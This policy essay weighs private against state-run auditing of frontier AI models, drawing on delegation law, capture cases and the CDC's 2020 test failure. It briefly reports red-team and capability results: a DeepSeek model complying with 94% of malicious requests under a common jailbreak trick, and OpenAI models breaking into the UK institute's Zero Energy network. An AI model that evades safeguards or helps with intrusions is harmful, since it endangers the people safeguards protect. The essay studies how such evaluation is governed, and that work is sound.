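But the definition limits which of its own tasks the government may contract out, not what private people may do for themselves. The Department of Agriculture confused the two when it called Creekstone's mad cow tests "inherently governmental", and an agency that used the phrase to justify a ban on private AI testing would make the same mistake.

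### Limits on delegating government power

A second legal doctrine, private nondelegation, comes closer to the Kantian worry. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces it to *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), a Supreme Court case about a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers negotiate wages and hours for everyone in their district. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it put small producers under the control of their competitors.

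Congress rewrote the law so that boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission had to approve them and could change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement because the producers worked under the commission's authority.

The court applied the same idea in 2025 to a private nonprofit that helps run a telephone subsidy fund. The nonprofit estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission sets the contributions. Challengers complained that the commission rubber-stamped the estimates. The court replied that the estimates take effect only with the agency's consent, and that this consent is enough "regardless of how freely given".

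Private enforcement has caused more trouble. Congress put a private corporation in charge of drug and safety rules in horse racing, under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission. The corporation can open investigations, impose fines and sue, and its penalties take effect immediately unless a delay is granted. Two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether this is constitutional. The Fifth Circuit found that it is not, because the commission reviews penalties only at the end of the process. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law, reasoning that the commission could write rules to tighten its control over the corporation. In September 2026, the losing parties in both cases were asking the Supreme Court to review the rulings.

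The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms, has faced a similar challenge. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes a D.C. Circuit case in which FINRA tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities through a fast-track process. The court concluded, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not do this before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the case. A brokerage firm needs FINRA membership to stay in business, so a review after its expulsion might come too late.

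None of these rulings bars private bodies from regulatory work altogether. Volokh (2024) goes further and argues that American law has no general rule against private delegation, only several narrower rules about who gives the power, who receives it and how they use it.

#### What this means for IVOs

Frazier's essay is the closest application of these cases to AI auditing, though it discusses proposals for an "AI FINRA" and does not mention IVOs by name. Frazier would let private bodies compete in research, testing and auditing. If a decision would force disclosure, punish a developer or keep a model off the market, a federal agency would have to make it or promptly review it before it took effect. This requirement is notable because Frazier is generally enthusiastic about private governance.

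By that standard, the IVOs in the FRONTIER Act look fairly safe from challenge, because only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model. Hadfield and Clark would allow private regulators to fine developers, and those regulators could face the same challenge as the horse racing corporation.

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes a scheme closer to the one in *Carter Coal*. Congress would turn the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, into a self-regulator that every large developer must join. Each member would have a seat on its board, so established companies would help write rules for their rivals. Thomas would add independent directors and give a federal agency the final say over rules and penalties, which is roughly how Congress fixed the coal law.

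Frazier warns that the more decisions an agency must approve, the slower the private body becomes, until it loses the speed that made it attractive. Yet weak supervision that satisfies a court may not satisfy a Kantian. If an official signs every report without reading it, the agency has consented, but the private auditor has still made the decision.

### Which functions need a public decision?

Of the five functions of AI governance, the case for having public authorities decide is strongest for enforcement, because penalties bind developers, and weakest for collecting evidence, because test results do not oblige anyone to act.

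Writing standards is partly a political task and partly a technical one. How much risk the public should bear is a question about values, and the citizens who would bear it have a claim to be heard. Engineers can settle technical matters among themselves, such as the format in which a developer must store its test records.

A developer that releases a risky model exposes strangers to danger without asking them, as drivers do. Officials don't approve each car trip. The public sets speed limits, and drivers make their own choices within them. A legislature could similarly set a maximum level of risk and let developers release any model that stays below it. Legitimacy requires public control over that limit. Whether officials should also approve every model depends on practical matters, such as how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it.

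A government can also keep control over releases without running the tests itself. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a national register of frontier models. Anyone could run tests, but developers would have to tell the government in confidence how they had built and tested each model. Business customers could buy access only to registered models. Only the government could suspend a model's registration if a serious danger appeared, and customers would then have to stop using it.

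#### When is a safeguard adequate?

Judging the evidence is the borderline case because it can combine a factual finding with a decision about acceptable risk. Suppose a safeguard blocks 98 of 100 attempts to get weapons advice from a model. An auditor can report that figure as a fact, but calling the safeguard "adequate" also means judging that two successes in 100 attempts are acceptable. That judgment depends on how dangerous the advice is and how much the public gains from the model.

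The FRONTIER Act calls for IVOs to make an even larger judgment, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its remaining catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, an average of 0.1 deaths a year. If the model speeds up medical research enough to save five lives a year, the benefits seem larger. If it mainly saves office workers ten million hours of paperwork, somebody has to decide how many hours are worth a life. The office workers may also live far from the people in danger. And some voters would pay a lot to avoid a disaster even when the average number of deaths is small.

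Two honest IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. An IVO that thought they did would have no concern to refer to the Secretary of Commerce, so it might decide the matter by its own values without any official considering them. Congress could avoid this by having the IVO estimate the risk and describe its doubts, and having an official weigh that risk against the benefits.

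Another solution is to define "adequate" in advance. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires developers to keep at least 500 questions their model should refuse and 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. A private tester then only has to count refusals. The difficult part is choosing the percentages and the questions, some of which are political in China. The Chinese government made those choices publicly, but its citizens had no vote on them, so a decision made by officials is not always democratic.

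A private judgment can also affect people who have never heard of the auditor. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, mention an Ohio bill under which a developer that submits to verification by a licensed IVO gains a legal presumption that it took reasonable care. Anyone the model injured would have to disprove this in court. By Cordelli's standard, that changes a stranger's legal position. This is a good reason for the public to control who gets a license, even though the intrusion is fairly small because the legislature wrote the rule and the judge can still find against the developer.

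### Outcomes, methods and the democratic deficit

Hadfield and Clark also worry about private bodies making public choices, which they call the "democratic deficit". They trace it to governments' habit of leaving the details of AI rules to industry standards organizations. In 1836 a private institute in Philadelphia wrote safety standards for steamboat boilers, and this raised few democratic concerns because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But people disagree about when a hiring system is biased, and the International Organization for Standardization has published technical guidance on how to measure bias. Its standards are also hard for citizens to get. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 of its AI standards and had to agree not to share them.

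In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcomes it wants, and licensed private regulators compete to find good methods of achieving them. Hadfield and Freedman argue that only a government can set rules for everyone, decide who is liable for harm, and grant or withdraw licenses. They write that a government's legitimacy "cannot be borrowed, purchased, or self-declared". Even leading supporters of private auditing, such as Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, want the state to keep a monopoly on some functions.

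Choosing a method also involves value judgments. Suppose a government tells private regulators to make sure hiring systems are fair. A company has 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 60 qualified people in the first and 40 in the second. A system that picks exactly the qualified applicants makes no mistakes, but it selects the groups at different rates. To select 50 from each, it would have to reject 10 qualified people from the first group and accept 10 unqualified people from the second. A regulator that chooses between accuracy and equal selection rates is deciding what fairness means.

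Tests for catastrophic risk involve similar choices. An evaluator might measure how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen, or how much it helps someone with a doctorate in biology. The same model could seem harmless in one test and alarming in the other. The choice of test reflects whether the evaluator worries more about the many people with little training or the few who are highly capable.

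Private regulators have less room for such choices when the required outcomes are precise. But catastrophes are too rare to measure safety by counting them, so the choice of test largely determines what the standard means in practice. Thomas adds that the government would have to develop and run its own tests to check whether private auditors' results were valid, which would duplicate much of the auditors' work.

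A government could require auditors to publish their most important choices, such as whether to test with novices or biologists, and let a public body overrule them. For ordinary agencies, Cordelli proposes adding citizens to the board, chosen by lot from the people a rule affects, with the power to veto regulations. Cordelli argues that they could do this without being experts, much as an informed citizen can spot a biased history syllabus without being able to write a better one. The public body overseeing auditors could include a similar panel, which would decide which threats an AI test must cover, while private auditors could still carry out the test.

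## How a sole state auditor can fail

A state auditor can have the right to judge AI models and still judge them badly. It might have too few testers, defer to the companies it examines, or take orders from a politician with a grudge. Private auditors can fail in similar ways. But if the state is the only auditor, the law has excluded other auditors who might have made up for its failures.

### Too few testers

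Stein and colleagues estimated that a country like the United States could need hundreds of public officials to audit AI directly. They took the staff numbers of public bodies in other risky industries and scaled them to an American AI industry worth $25 billion. The 1,800 people who audit aircraft scaled to 600–900 AI auditors, and the 1,200 for medical devices scaled to 100–200. The estimate based on company accounts, where officials mainly supervise private auditors, was fewer than 30. In aviation and medical devices, 70–90% of the staff are technical specialists.

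Stein and colleagues admit that the figures are rough. Scaling raised the nuclear cybersecurity figure from 40 people to 1,250–2,000. The AI industry has also grown a lot since 2024, but a company can double its subscriptions without creating another model to audit.

Counting audits gives another rough estimate of the staff a state auditor would need. Suppose six developers each release four major models a year, and each model needs an investigation in four areas, such as hacking and biological weapons. That makes 96 investigations a year. If each one takes a dozen testers one month, the auditor needs 96 full-time testers. If each takes a dozen testers three months, it needs 288. None of those testers would have time to invent better tests or to recheck a model when its developer changes it after release.

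Britain is close to the lower figure. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to government supercomputers. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The United States is much further away. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If a tester costs $250,000 a year, the whole budget pays for 40 testers and leaves nothing for computing. The center has also struggled to keep a director. It hired and fired one within days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down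 as CAISI Director*, 2026), and the head of the center's parent agency has been filling in since.

Ball expects Congress to underfund an AI regulator even if both parties support its work. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces American limits on exports of AI chips. Those limits have often had bipartisan support, yet when Ball wrote in 2025 the bureau was short of money, relied on outdated computer systems and faced a possible budget cut. Ball adds that auditors will need to use AI, and that government agencies are usually slow to adopt new technology. An auditor who searches a developer's records with outdated tools may miss problems that a newer model would find.

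The best reply is that governments can choose to pay for capacity, as Britain has. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would write the American center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Stein and colleagues suggest combining public money with industry fees. If six developers paid $10 million each, the center would have seven times its present budget.

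Hiring may also be less of an obstacle than critics think. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) warns that the government would have to outbid the world's richest companies for engineers, but it is arguing against a state-built chatbot, which would need far more engineers than an auditor does. Ball concedes in a footnote that the British and American institutes had, by most accounts, hired well. Private auditors face the same shortage. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands.

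Still, a law against private auditing could take effect immediately, while hiring 200 specialists could take years. The United States would have very little auditing in the meantime.

### One place to lobby

Ball's second criticism is about regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve an interest group instead of the public. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, bankers and journalists, whose professions are among the most powerful lobbies in the country. If a single agency regulated AI, they could all lobby it for rules that protect their jobs. Lawyers, for example, might ask it to require that a licensed lawyer check every legal document an AI system writes. Ball thinks legislators should settle such conflicts in the open instead of leaving them to a supposedly technical agency.

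He worries less about technology companies seeking rules to keep out competitors, which he says they have rarely done in recent decades. But an agency that knows less than the companies it regulates will find it hard not to defer to them, even if everyone involved is honest.

The lobbying argument is strongest against an agency that can write rules for every use of AI. A teachers' union would have little to gain from lobbying a state auditor that may only test for catastrophic risks. Ball's own licensing commission would also be a single place to lobby, but its narrow powers would give groups less reason to lobby it.

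State inspectors can become too friendly with an industry. The Minerals Management Service used to inspect American offshore oil platforms and collect the government's oil royalties. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that inspectors in its Lake Charles, Louisiana, office had accepted meals, hunting trips and football tickets from oil companies, mostly before 2007. One of them inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there, and found no violations. The government paid these inspectors, not the companies they inspected, but that was not enough to keep them independent.

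State AI testers have ties to industry too. The British institute's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist has worked at leading AI companies. This experience is probably one reason the institute is good at its job. The Treasury's October announcement also included a new biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in free use of their models. The laboratory is separate from the institute and will look for biological threats instead of auditing AI companies. But a state auditor that accepted a similar gift would risk losing it by failing the donors' models.

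Private auditors are hardly safer from capture. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic would be "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo said the auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and find it harder to criticize people who have become their friends. A government can reduce this danger for any auditor by rotating its staff and making them wait before taking a job in the industry.

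A company that only the state can audit needs just one friendly examiner, as does a developer that can choose its auditor. If an independent laboratory can also test the model and publish its findings, the company has to win over both the state examiner and the laboratory.

### Punishing and favoring companies

An agency that alone decides whether AI models may go on sale has great power over the companies that make them. It can ask a company the president dislikes for another month of tests, or approve a model from a company he likes with little scrutiny. No government has yet used a compulsory AI safety audit this way, because hardly any have the power. But recent disputes give some idea of what could happen.

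The most serious dispute was between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which had won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and argued that a contractor should not decide how the military operates. Anthropic answered that its models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI.

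In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked both measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticizing it in public. She noted that the Defense Department could have just stopped using Anthropic's models. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, under a different law, while it considered the case.

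A government is entitled to choose its suppliers, and reasonable people can disagree about who should set limits on military AI. But to act against Anthropic, the administration had to use an unusual legal power and defend it in court within weeks. If Anthropic had needed a sole state auditor's approval to release its next model, officials could have quietly delayed the release, and a judge would have found it hard to tell whether they were retaliating or being cautious.

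An official can also treat a political disagreement as a fault in the model. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, complaining that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He argued that the companies might be misleading consumers by presenting biased answers as neutral. Critics replied that a ranking of presidents is an opinion, which the First Amendment protects.

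Favoritism is harder to prove. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The Commerce Secretary used the report to warn against relying on foreign AI, and some supporters of open models dismissed it as a political attack. The findings may well be right. Skeptics could run their own tests because DeepSeek had published its models' weights, but an activity ban would have prevented them from doing so.

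CAISI has since moved closer to the president. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official cited coordination problems as the reason. The center had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August Congress began asking why. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

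Legislators can make abuse harder by giving the auditor's director a fixed term, setting deadlines for decisions and requiring written reasons that a court can review. These protections would help under any arrangement, because a government could also threaten a private auditor's license. But if the law banned everyone except the state from auditing, a developer that went to court would have no independent test results to show the judge.

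Fear of punishment could make the tests worse. Ball points out that developers will have to share commercially sensitive information with whoever oversees them, and they may hold back if an aggressive regulator could use it against them. Legal requirements are less effective at getting engineers to volunteer that something looks odd than at obtaining documents.

### The coronavirus tests of 2020

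A state auditor can also just make a mistake. This can do a lot of damage when other testers are shut out, as happened in the United States in February 2020, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had quickly developed a test for the virus. The FDA authorized it for emergency use on February 4, and the CDC began sending kits to state and local public health laboratories. Before using the kits on patients, the laboratories tried them on samples that contained no virus, and many got positive results. The CDC acknowledged the problem publicly on February 12, and most of these laboratories had to keep sending their samples to the CDC in Atlanta.

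Hospital and university laboratories could have helped. Many design their own tests, and the FDA had generally let them do so without its approval. But once the government declared an emergency, the FDA expected them to get an emergency authorization first, so a procedure meant to speed up testing slowed it down. Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington, emailed an application to the FDA and then learned that he also had to send a copy by post.

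Another group in Seattle had been collecting nasal swabs for a flu study and wanted to test them for the coronavirus. Officials refused, partly because the group's laboratory was not certified for clinical work and the participants had not agreed to such a test. In late February the researchers tested the swabs anyway. They soon found the virus in a teenager who had not traveled recently, a strong sign that it was spreading locally, but officials told them to stop testing.

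On February 26 the FDA let public health laboratories use the CDC's kit without its most troublesome component. On February 29 it made a larger change, allowing certified laboratories to start using tests they had designed and checked themselves if they applied for authorization within 15 business days. By then the CDC had tested only a few hundred people, while South Korea had tested more than 80,000. South Korea also required official approval, but its officials had met with test manufacturers in January and authorized the first commercial kit on February 4, the same day the FDA authorized the CDC's.

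#### What the reviews found

In April 2020 the FDA said the CDC had not followed its own protocol when it made the kits. In a 2021 study, CDC scientists found that synthetic viral material had contaminated one component and that another had a design flaw that could produce a false positive. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes both agencies, concluded in 2023 that weak internal controls at the CDC had led to the failure.

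A 2022 review by the same inspector general found that the FDA had repeatedly changed its policies to make more tests available, even though this often meant knowing less about their quality. The worst example was antibody tests, which show whether someone has had the virus in the past. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell these without authorization. Inaccurate tests flooded the market, and the agency tightened the rules in May. Two senior FDA officials later wrote that the March policy had been flawed.

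#### What the episode implies for AI

Outsiders found the CDC's mistake within days because dozens of public laboratories tried the kit on samples with known results. But they could do little about it because they had no other test they could legally use. Excluding other tests therefore delayed the remedy more than it hid the error.

An AI auditor's mistake might take longer to find, because no one has a frontier model known to be free of dangerous abilities that testers could use like the virus-free sample. A government could partly make up for this by planting a known flaw in a model and checking whether its auditors find it. It would still need other testers to find flaws that nobody planted.

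The rule that held back the laboratories was also milder than an activity ban. It resembled exclusive legal effect, because the government controlled which tests could be used to diagnose patients. That control left a faulty kit as the only authorized test for more than three weeks. South Korea's experience suggests that official approval can work much better when officials approve outside tests quickly. The antibody tests show the danger of requiring no approval at all.

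Some of the harm was particular to an epidemic. If cases double every three days, one case becomes about fifty in the 17 days between the CDC's admission and the FDA's change of policy. A late AI audit usually does less damage, because a developer that needs approval has to wait. The two situations are more alike when a dangerous model is already in public use and the only authorized tester is testing the wrong things. Besides exclusion, the CDC's narrow rules about whom to test and shortages of supplies also limited early testing.

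### What state testers do well

State testers can also be excellent. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had built the test in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre after an Anthropic model solved an easier one in April. Few private auditors have everything such work requires, which includes skilled staff, access to models with their safeguards switched off and people who know how to secure a network.

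The test also shows how hard it is to keep up with new models. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reported that the institute had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer". *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A mistake in the setup had given the model a head start, and no security team was defending the network. Readers can allow for the mistake because it is public, but few outsiders could have discovered it, since they would have needed the institute's network and a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

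The institute has published findings unwelcome to both industry and government. In November it said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Another study by the institute found that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

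This is good evidence that a government can test frontier models well, but weaker evidence for a monopoly, because the institute doesn't have one. Private evaluators test many of the same models, so a careless result could embarrass it. Developers also give it access voluntarily, and they might be less open with an agency that could block a release.

State inspectors may also have knowledge that a fixed schedule of audits would leave unused. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues studied state inspectors in Gujarat, where they had earlier run their trial of private pollution auditors. The regulator doubled the rate of inspections at some factories, choosing the extra visits at random, but these factories complied only slightly more often. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on the visits the regulator chose itself.

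Duflo and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of choosing which factories to inspect. When the regulator chose, it visited half of the factories less than once a year, but might make ten visits a year to those it expected to pollute most. The researchers estimated that inspections targeted this way reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

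An official who knows that one AI company often rushes its safety reviews could likewise focus testers' time on that company. But an official who is free to choose targets can also single out a company for political reasons. The study also did not compare state inspectors with private ones, and a state AI auditor could use its local knowledge alongside private auditors.

### Private audits with public oversight

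In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors favor mostly private audits, partly so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on governments for expertise, staff and speed. Brundage, the lead author, runs a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. Under their proposal, auditors would get deep access to private information, including a model's inner workings, and could interview company staff. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would supervise them and could take away their accreditation. The government would have the final say on the nonprofit's standards.

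They also argue that AI products change too quickly for occasional inspections. A finding can become misleading within days if the developer updates the model. They propose attaching conditions to each finding, withdrawing it when those conditions no longer hold, and using automated monitoring between major audits. A state doing all of this alone would need even more staff than the earlier estimates suggest.

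They also describe four levels of assurance and acknowledge that nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. State officials would use the same immature methods, and an official approval from the only permitted auditor might sound more certain than it was.

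Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that would gain from its advice. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce evaluate models, UL Solutions certifies products, and the AI Underwriting Company works on insuring AI. Fathom promotes private verification, and Ball is also an author. Others come from universities, and the paper states that authorship does not mean endorsing every claim. Robert Trager of Oxford co-wrote both this paper and Stein and colleagues' study, which would have officials take part directly in the most dangerous tests. So even people who agree on a mixed arrangement can sign papers that divide the work quite differently.
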